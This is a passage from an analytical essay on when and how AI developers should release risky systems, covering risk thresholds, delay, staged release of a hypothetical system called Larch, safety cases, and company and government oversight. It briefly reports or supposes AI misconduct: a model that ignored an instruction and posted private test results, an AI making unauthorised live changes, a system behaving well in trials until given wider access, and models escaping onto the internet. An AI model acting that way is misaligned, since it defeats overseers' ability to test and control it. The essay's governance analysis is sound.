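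Developers have mostly avoided setting ceilings of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) drew on the practice of other industries to explain how companies could use them, but found that AI companies used capability thresholds instead. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they don't commit a company to any view of how much danger is acceptable.

Many developers now judge a model by the risk it adds rather than by the total risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Their baselines differ, and some compare their model with human performance. If the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. Suppose the limit on added risk is 0.02%, and each new model adds 0.015% to the risk left by the one before. Every release passes, but after 40 of them the total has risen by 0.6%.

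The three rules can lead to different decisions about the same system. The table shows the results of applying a ceiling of 0.1%, an added-risk limit of 0.02% and the cost-benefit rule to four imagined systems. In each case the disaster would cost $100 trillion.

| System | Risk if released | Risk if confined | Added benefit | Added expected harm | Ceiling | Added risk | Cost-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
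| Larch, when attackers already have a similar system | 0.30% | 0.29% | $50 billion | $10 billion | Confine | Release | Release |
| A designer of medicines | 0.25% | 0.05% | $400 billion | $200 billion | Confine | Confine | Release |
| A programming assistant | 0.06% | 0.01% | $20 billion | $50 billion | Release | Confine | Confine |
| A writer of computer games | 0.02% | 0.01% | $5 billion | $10 billion | Release | Release | Confine |

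Only the cost-benefit rule takes account of what people would gain. It rejects the game writer, whose low risk still outweighs its benefits, and accepts the designer of medicines despite a one-in-400 chance of killing 10 million people. Someone who would gain nothing from the new medicines might reasonably object to that risk. A ceiling would protect that person, and it doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life. But a ceiling alone would allow the release of the programming assistant, which does more harm than good on average.

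A developer can reduce these faults by first excluding any release that exceeds the ceiling, then applying the cost-benefit rule to the rest. The designer of medicines would have to wait for better safeguards, and neither the programming assistant nor the game writer would pass. If the ceiling is meant to limit the total danger from many releases, the developer also has to lower it as the number of releases grows.

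The first case in the table is the hardest for anyone who relies on a risk ceiling. Attackers already have a system similar to Larch, so the risk is nearly three times the ceiling whether or not the developer releases Larch. Confinement lowers the risk by only 0.01%, which isn't enough to bring it under the ceiling. The developer could do more to reduce the danger from both systems by using Larch to find faults and helping hospitals repair them.

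## Whether to wait, and how to release in stages

A developer that decides against releasing a system today can reconsider next month, but it can't take back weights it has already published. Delaying release is therefore a separate option from refusing it. Delay makes sense if the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision, and if the value of that knowledge outweighs the disadvantages of waiting.

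### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the option value of waiting, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until better information arrives. They considered an owner who could preserve or develop a piece of wild land without knowing how much people would later value either use. The owner can still develop wild land later, but can't restore it after development. If better information is on its way, the chance to use it counts in favour of preservation, even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

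Delay also does permanent harm. If a patient dies because hospitals went without Larch for six months, releasing it later can't help that patient. Waiting keeps open the choice of whether to release Larch, but perhaps not for long if a rival is about to release a similar system.

Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 30 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't, in billions of dollars, and that there is a 2% chance that it is unsafe. On average, releasing it now is worth

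0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 9.4

Waiting cuts the benefit to 25, because people go without the system for a while, but gives the developer time to run a test. If the system fails, the developer keeps it confined and neither gains nor loses. If the test catches a share c of unsafe systems and never fails a safe one, waiting is worth

0.98 × 25 − 0.02 × (1 − c) × 1,000 = 4.5 + 20c

| Unsafe systems the test catches | Value of waiting | Value of releasing now |
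|---|---|---|
| All | 24.5 | 9.4 |
| Half | 14.5 | 9.4 |
| None | 4.5 | 9.4 |

Waiting is worthwhile if the test catches more than 24.5% of unsafe systems. Even a mediocre test is worth having when the possible loss is so much larger than the benefit. False alarms raise this threshold. If the test catches half of the unsafe systems, waiting is worthwhile only if the test wrongly fails fewer than about one in five safe systems.

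If the chance that the system is unsafe is 4% instead of 2%, immediate release is worth −11.2, so a developer that had to choose today would keep the system confined for good. Waiting for the test that catches half of unsafe systems is worth 4, which the developer would lose by permanently ruling out release before the test.

Waiting is worth much less if the developer can withdraw the system after release. If a quick withdrawal would cut the loss from 1,000 to 100, immediate release is worth 27.4 at the original 2% risk, which is more than waiting for even a perfect test is worth. The case for delay is therefore much stronger before a developer publishes weights than before it opens access through its own servers.

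A delay needs a stated question, a test that could answer it and an end date. Without a question and a test, the developer gets the bottom row of the table, where waiting is worth less than half as much as releasing now. For Larch, the question might be whether it changes live systems without permission when it gets stuck. The developer could test this in 500 simulated situations where Larch gets stuck, and decide on 1 March. The developer should also write down beforehand which results would lead it to release Larch, because a test can't improve a decision that would be the same whatever the results.

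The end date guards against endless postponement. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the problem to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. People who would rather wait can likewise postpone a launch every time the date arrives. The developer may still choose a second delay when the end date comes, but it should have to justify it from scratch, with a new question or a better test.

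### Models of the best time to release

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, also examines how quickly society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Their model assumes that a new technology makes productivity grow faster in every sector that adopts it but could cause serious harm through misuse, and that society learns more about this risk over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, and should usually speed up as people become more confident that the technology is safe. If the harm would grow in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

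Bostrom's models concern a much larger decision, when to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, if the only options were to launch now or never, launching would be the better choice at any risk of extinction below 97%.

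But people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
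| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough. If it is very slow, waiting hardly makes the launch safer, and people die of other causes in the meantime.

Under these assumptions, waiting should end when the remaining risk of extinction has fallen to

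(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. If research halves the risk every year, r is 0.69 and the formula gives about 3.4%. Bostrom's model therefore accepts about a one-in-30 chance of killing everyone, because in each further year of delay 2.5% of people would die anyway.

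The results depend heavily on what counts as a harm of waiting. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the danger that another catastrophe strikes humanity first, which is much less likely in any one year than an individual's death. If that background risk is h a year and research reduces the AI risk at a continuous yearly rate r, waiting should end when the AI risk has fallen to h ÷ (h + r). With a background risk of 0.1% a year and research that halves the AI risk every year, the threshold is about 0.14%. Starting from a 20% risk, people should wait about seven years, compared with 2.6 in Bostrom's model. If research removed only 5% of the risk each year, the threshold would be about 2%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

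Bostrom's longer models are more relevant to a developer that already has a system in confinement. He divides the wait into the time before the system is built and any pause between then and full deployment. Before it is built, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have it, he expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He assumes the initial burst, though, and nobody has measured it.

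In another version, the keepers don't know how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and they run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% chance passes eight times out of ten, so the tests identify terrible systems much better than moderately dangerous ones. The tests still improve the expected outcome, because the keepers can launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than choosing a launch date in advance. Bostrom notes that this helps only if those in charge act on the results.

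Bostrom's numbers depend on assumptions that a critic can reject. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk in his simplest model would fall from 97% to 33%. Valuing each year of life 3% less than the year before can also change the best choice. With a 50% risk and research that removes 1% of it each year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for doing so. Bostrom cautions that his analysis leaves out other important considerations and does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help, and a pause in one place may move the work to less scrupulous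 developers.

For a release like Larch's, the structure of Bostrom's models matters more than their figures. Larch isn't expected to give anyone another thousand years of life, so people lose much less by waiting than they do in the models. But as in the models, the developer gains most from the first months with the finished system, and should set a release policy that depends on the evidence rather than on a fixed date.

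### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of training its next model, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

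This delay concerned training, not release. The model did not exist yet, so Anthropic could not use the time to test it, and on Bostrom's assumptions a pause before a system exists produces less safety than one afterwards. Security work is an exception, because a thief can copy weights as soon as they exist, so a developer has to protect its computers before training starts. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and began moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

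This delay is fairly well designed because it has a review date and the stated aim of making the weights harder to steal and improving alignment. But Anthropic has not said what result it would consider sufficient. The number of repaired faults is a weak measure, because 18,000 repairs could leave a system nearly secure or still highly vulnerable.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. The blogger believes the delay was real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence of a real delay than the November announcement.

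Amodei had suggested in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Six weeks is only 6–12% of that time, which may be enough to repair servers but is probably too little to work out how to align a much more capable model. A company acting alone can't easily wait longer, because its delay becomes less useful once a competitor catches up. Bostrom nevertheless considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, partly because it ends by itself and needs no enforcement.

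Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day limit on using a new model to research future ones. The limit covers only models that advance the frontier, and staff may still use these for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared them for internal use. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which kinds of research are permitted.

The 14-day wait serves more to limit the pace of development than to test each model. If models one day built their successors almost instantly, the wait would still allow only about 26 generations a year, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would allow only four to six. At present a new model takes much longer than 14 days to build, so the wait adds little burden or delay. It has an end date but no stated question to answer, though Anthropic could give it one by running a fixed set of tests during the two weeks and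 extending the wait if the results were bad.

Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company will hold back some models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Tests could check whether the systems meet that standard, for instance by having people try to misuse the model and counting how many attempts the systems catch. Anthropic has not announced the standard or a date.

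### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a system in stages instead of waiting or releasing it fully at once. It can let a few people use the system, watch what happens and then decide whether to go further. Each stage brings some of the benefits early and also works as a test.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of staged release. The company published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so releasing the full model added little to what anyone could already do. OpenAI also reported that it had so far found no strong evidence of misuse.

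The stages let OpenAI compare each version with the one before and cancel later releases if it chose to. But OpenAI published the weights each time, so it could not withdraw a model once it was out. A few months without apparent problems from a small model were also weak evidence that a larger one, which wrote more convincingly, would be safe. In August, before OpenAI had finished, two Brown University graduates published their own version of the full-size model, which removed most of the benefit of further delay.

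By 2026 OpenAI was staging access to a single model instead of releasing larger and larger versions. OpenAI describes three stages:

- In research, the company trains and tests a model in sealed environments. It relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system.
- In internal deployment, the model can reach more, so its alignment and the controls on its permissions become more important. OpenAI monitors every internal use that involves tools.
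- In external deployment, outside people and organisations get access.

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Safeguards that were sufficient in a sealed laboratory may be useless once employees have connected the model to their messages and code. Earlier policy placed less weight on the steps before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, but required them during development only for models at the Critical level.

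A developer can expand a release by increasing the number of users, the system's access to the world, or its autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person's approval. The developer should change only one of these at a time. If Larch's developer adds 200 hospitals and lets Larch make repairs in the same week, and incidents then double, nobody will know which change was responsible.

The best order for the release stages depends on which harm the developer fears. If it mainly fears misuse, it can give a powerful version to a few trusted users first and admit strangers last. If it mainly fears losing control of the AI, it can start by giving many users a version with little access, and increase the AI's autonomy last. Larch could cause both kinds of harm, so its developer starts with trusted firms and increases Larch's autonomy last.

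| Stage | Users | What Larch may do | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's staff | Find faults in copies of hospital networks | Larch stays within its task even when stuck |
| 2 | 20 security firms | The same | Monitoring catches staged attempts at misuse |
| 3 | 20 security firms | Read live networks and report faults | People check the reports before acting on them |
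| 4 | 20 security firms | Make live repairs that a person has approved | Reviewers reject faulty repairs planted as a test, and engineers can undo any repair |
| 5 | 500 hospitals | The same | A rehearsed withdrawal is still faster than the harm |
| 6 | 500 hospitals | Make routine repairs without approval | Nothing suggests that wider use would be more dangerous |

In the earlier tests, Larch succeeded in 3% of attacks when live changes were its only addition, but in 27% when it had all four additions. The developer therefore takes away internet reading, notes and extra computing power when it allows live repairs at stage 4. A later stage can be more restrictive than an earlier one in some respects.

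Each stage should last long enough for faults to appear. A bad repair to a hospital's backup system may do no visible harm until somebody needs the backup, so a week without problems is weak evidence that the repair was sound. Testing also has to continue after release, since users keep finding new uses for a system. METR lists evaluation during training, before deployment and after deployment as a common element of developers' safety policies.

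### When to step back

The developer should decide before each stage what would make it return to the previous one. Larch's developer might go back a stage if Larch took any action outside its task, if someone got past the safeguards, or if monitoring stopped working. It shouldn't wait for proof of harm, because a false alarm at stage 4 inconveniences 20 firms for a week, while a real fault that reached stage 6 could affect 500 hospitals.

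In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew a long-running research model that had acted without its users' permission. According to Transformer, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly. OpenAI could restore the model later under tighter limits, so it did not have to abandon the model or prove that it was harmless. This makes a temporary withdrawal easier to accept than a permanent ban.

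A developer may still hesitate to step back if it has announced a release date or if its customers have paid. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a related problem, in which a developer learns privately about a technology's dangers and has little reason to report them honestly to a regulator who would prefer more caution. They find that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from rules that resemble regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials where the developer works freely up to a fixed limit but can't go beyond it. Taxes or subsidies within the limit could distort the developer's decision to stop when it learns bad news. A cap on the number of hospitals at each stage would work similarly, as long as Larch's developer couldn't raise it alone.

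### What small stages miss

Small stages reveal frequent faults but usually miss rare ones. Suppose 20 hospitals use Larch for three months, which gives 60 hospital-months. If Larch makes a dangerous mistake once in every 20 hospital-months on average, the developer has about a 95% chance of seeing it. If the mistake occurs only once in 1,000 hospital-months, the chance is about 6%. If Larch were then released to 5,000 hospitals, that rarer mistake would happen about five times a month.

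By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3,000 site-months without a failure to be reasonably sure that the failure rate was below one per 1,000 site-months. That would take more than 12 years with 20 sites but six months with 500. The stages therefore have to grow, and the size of each increase determines how much harm an undetected fault could do. After a stage without failures, the true rate could still be high enough to cause about three failures in another stage of the same size. The developer should therefore be prepared for up to about six failures if the next stage is twice as large, and up to about 30 if it is ten times as large.

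That may be acceptable if each failure inconveniences one hospital for an hour, but not if a single failure could spread to all of them. A small stage is a low-risk test only when the possible harm is small too. In the earlier example, a trial with 1% of users that risked 1% of the loss would have an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 20 for full release. But if one user in the trial could set off the whole disaster, the trial could be nearly as dangerous as full release.

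Some faults don't appear until many copies are running. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took up a method that one of them had found, and a trial with five agents might not have shown this. Larch's repairs might be harmless at one hospital but overload a supplier's servers when 3,000 hospitals apply them on the same night. Attackers also have more reason to study a system once thousands of targets depend on it, and the trusted users in the early stages are the least likely to attempt misuse.

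More stages also do little against a system that recognises a trial and behaves well until it has wider access.

The developer can look in advance for some faults that arise at scale by simulating thousands of hospitals together, with testers playing the attackers. It can also prevent some by staggering repairs so that no more than 50 hospitals receive the same change on one night. If a repair brings down a supplier's servers, engineers have a day to stop it before it reaches the next 50.

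## Who decides, and how strong the evidence must be

A developer that releases a system in stages has to judge before each stage whether the evidence is good enough to proceed. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so the decision often depends on who has to prove their case. The rule could be to release the system unless somebody shows it is dangerous, or to confine it unless somebody shows it is safe.

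### The burden of proof

Suppose two keepers are deciding about Larch, each using a different one of the two rules. Both start by estimating a 10% chance that Larch would do serious harm on a live network without instructions. Both use the test described earlier, which safe systems pass 95% of the time and dangerous ones 30%. The first keeper treats Larch as shown to be dangerous if the chance is above 50%, and the second treats it as shown to be safe if the chance is below 1%.

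| Evidence | Chance that Larch is dangerous | Release unless shown dangerous | Confine unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | Release | Confine |
| One pass | 3.4% | Release | Confine |
| Two passes | 1.1% | Release | Confine |
| Three passes | 0.35% | Release | Release |
| One failure | 61% | Confine | Confine |

In the first three rows, the keepers agree about the evidence and still make opposite decisions. The first keeper would release even an untested system, so a developer under that rule has a reason not to look for problems. Under the second rule, the developer has to pay for tests but may choose easy ones. If dangerous systems always recognise the test, the second keeper never releases Larch, however often it passes.

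The 50% and 1% limits are arbitrary, but a developer can derive a limit from what is at stake. If a safe system would bring a benefit B and a dangerous one would cause a loss L, release is worthwhile on average when

chance that the system is dangerous < B ÷ (B + L)

With a benefit of $30 billion and a loss of $1,000 billion, the limit is 2.9%. If a quick withdrawal would cut the loss to $100 billion, the limit rises to 23%. After one pass, the developer could therefore offer Larch through its own servers but should not publish the weights. Releases that are harder to reverse should require stronger evidence of safety.

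The United States changed the burden of proof for new medicines in 1962. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to submit safety tests, but it could start selling the drug if the government raised no objection within a fixed time. After thalidomide, a sedative sold in many other countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress amended the act. A company must now wait for approval and provide "substantial evidence" from controlled studies that the drug works. As a result, patients wait longer for new drugs, and some die before the drugs are approved. Drug trials are easier to rely on than tests of an AI, because an AI might behave better during a test than after its release.

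Parole is closer to the AI case, because a parole board has to predict how someone will behave in freedom from how they behaved under guard. In England and Wales, under the Crime (Sentences) Act 1997, the Parole Board may order the release of a life prisoner who has served the minimum term only if it is satisfied that the public no longer needs the protection of keeping them in prison. Most prisoners with fixed sentences are released at a set point without having to meet such a test. The board hears about a released prisoner who commits another crime, but never finds out which of those it kept inside would have been harmless. An AI's keepers have the same problem, and it may make them too cautious. But a prisoner has a personal claim to freedom, whereas the main losses from confining an AI fall on the people who could have used it.

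### What a safety case contains

A developer that has to prove its system safe can present a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a developer would also explain why a system is safe enough to build.

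The case starts with a precise claim. For example, Larch's developer might claim that giving 20 security firms six months of access, through its own servers, to a version that only reports faults adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the chance of mass harm. The developer then divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | A reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
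| Larch seldom succeeds in an attack if it can't change live systems | 3% success in 1,000 simulated attempts | Do technicians apply its suggestions without reading them? |
| The firms won't misuse it | Background checks and contracts | How many employees share each account? |
| Monitoring would catch misuse | It caught 48 of 50 staged attempts | Did the people posing as attackers know how the monitor works? |
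| Staff could withdraw Larch in time | A rehearsal that took 3 hours 36 minutes | Would the withdrawal work if the usual controls failed? |

A reviewer can challenge the evidence, for example by repeating the simulated attacks with better tools. They can also accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim. Catching 48 of 50 attempts by the developer's own staff is weak evidence of how often a patient attacker who learns from each failure would be caught. The most valuable objection is often that the case omits a danger. The table doesn't cover the theft of Larch's weights, which would make the contracts and the withdrawal plan useless.

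The reviewer should also check whether several claims depend on the same assumption. If monitoring and withdrawal rely on the same activity logs, a fault that hides Larch's actions from the logs would defeat both.

A well-structured safety case can still be wrong if its writers have already made up their minds. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. AI developers have more reason than most to make that assumption, since they chose to build the system and want to sell it. Their reviewers should therefore have nothing to gain from a favourable answer.

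OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for safety cases cover the training of new models, not their deployment, and the company admits that it still only aspires to the rigour of aviation. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that even full implementation would be enough, but thinks it would be a vast improvement on current practice. Starting with training makes sense for loss of control, because models have reached the internet before anyone released them. But a safety case for training can't show that release is safe, because it doesn't have to consider outside users or what they connect to the model. In November OpenAI reported that safety cases and its other new requirements were slowing its releases.

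### Who decides inside the companies

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (April 2025). The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that the two bodies "may" review and oversee its decisions about models and safeguards, so it is unclear which decisions must go to them.

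Other companies have similar arrangements. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind sends its response plan to internal councils for approval when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors.

These bodies know more about the system than anybody else, but most of their members work for the company or owe duties to it. They also face pressure from investors. Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after it became a listed company. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Investors did not obviously punish the delay, but one day's price is weak evidence of how they would react to a cancelled product.

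Outside evaluators have less to lose from bad news than the company does. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That would have been hard to establish from public information. But the company decides what evaluators may see. thezvi writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

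Evaluators also can't stop a release. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government agency, would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend precautions, but it would not approve or block their deployment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

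### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. If the company doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

The defence is that if the more careful developers stop alone, the less careful ones will determine how fast AI develops, and the careful ones will lose the money and influence they could have used to improve safety. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

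Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. The leading companies are close together, so if each will pause only with a significant lead, none will pause, even if they all consider the danger unacceptable. thezvi also finds no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that safe development had become impossible, or why he would then stop.

OpenAI has had a similar exception since April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk doesn't increase. That condition makes OpenAI's exception narrower, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

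Anthropic has so far behaved better than its critics might have expected. In November it delayed training and paused general releases, even though, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but its competitors can't count on it to pause again unless it makes a promise.

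### When any one keeper can release

Independent decisions can go wrong even if no keeper is greedy or afraid of falling behind. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examine cases in which any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everybody.

Suppose five keepers hold copies of the same dangerous system, and any of them could publish the weights, which the others couldn't undo. Each studies the evidence independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases the system. With 20 keepers, that chance rises to 88%.

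The keeper that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release the AI. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend a principle of conformity, under which each keeper gives weight to the others' judgement instead of acting only on its own. If the five keepers release the AI only when at least three agree, the chance of a wrong release falls from 41% to 0.9%. Even without a vote, a keeper that alone favours release should take this as a sign that it may have missed something.

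Giving every keeper a veto makes it more likely that a safe system stays confined. If each of five keepers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks a beneficial release. Voting also helps little if the keepers all rely on the same flawed test. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and they always err together, the chance of a wrong release is 10% whether one of them decides or all five vote.

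Companies can share test results and agree on a common standard, but any of them can leave a voluntary agreement. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's view that the public would be in danger if even one company retreated from its commitments.

### What governments can require or block

The European Union has the strongest general power of this kind. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission may act too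 late if the harm happens quickly or the weights are already public.

American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires a developer to get official approval before release. In June, OpenAI asked Congress for a federal framework similar to Illinois's SB 315 but opposed letting federal evaluators block deployment, so the Illinois measure probably doesn't depend on such a power either.

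Disclosure can expose a reckless developer, but a company may write its public documents mainly to satisfy the law. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Internal deployment also gets less attention than external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, applies to models the company has deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only when a model might evade oversight.

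The US federal government has asked for access more often than it has claimed a right to refuse release. aicentral's *Free to Build* describes a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days, but the administration shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Yet in June the government also used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5, although Congress did not design those controls for judging whether a model is safe.

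The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Amodei notes that it also encourages companies across the industry to take steps similar to embedding evaluators. The accord gives outsiders a common standard for criticising the companies, but it is voluntary, and nobody can use it in court to stop a release.

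Several bills in Congress would go further. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November but may move again when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Democrats could still face opposition from the White House.

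### Amodei's proposal to block unsafe models

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) called for aviation-style testing. Under that proposal, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. His proposal of 30 November would also require developers to assess the risks of training and internal deployment, and government agencies or licensed organisations would carry out mandatory tests. If a model crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in its safeguards, regulators could block its training or deployment.

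Above the threshold, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they negligently cause, even if they followed the new rules. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants federal law to set a minimum that most state laws could exceed.

Some critics think the plan gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that costly rules would protect the leading companies. A single regulator removes the unilateralist's curse, but it makes everyone depend on one institution's judgement. Independent technical advice and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

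Others think the plan is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI argues that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models case by case, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This objection is serious if regulators approve whatever they can't prove dangerous. Refusing approval when the evidence is poor would partly answer it, but regulators might then have to refuse nearly everything, which would amount to the pause that Amodei opposes.

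Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a law based on it. He points to a draft federal bill that the company promoted in the autumn. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded to criticism of the draft by saying that it left out some of what the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that the aim was for the Department of Commerce to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request.

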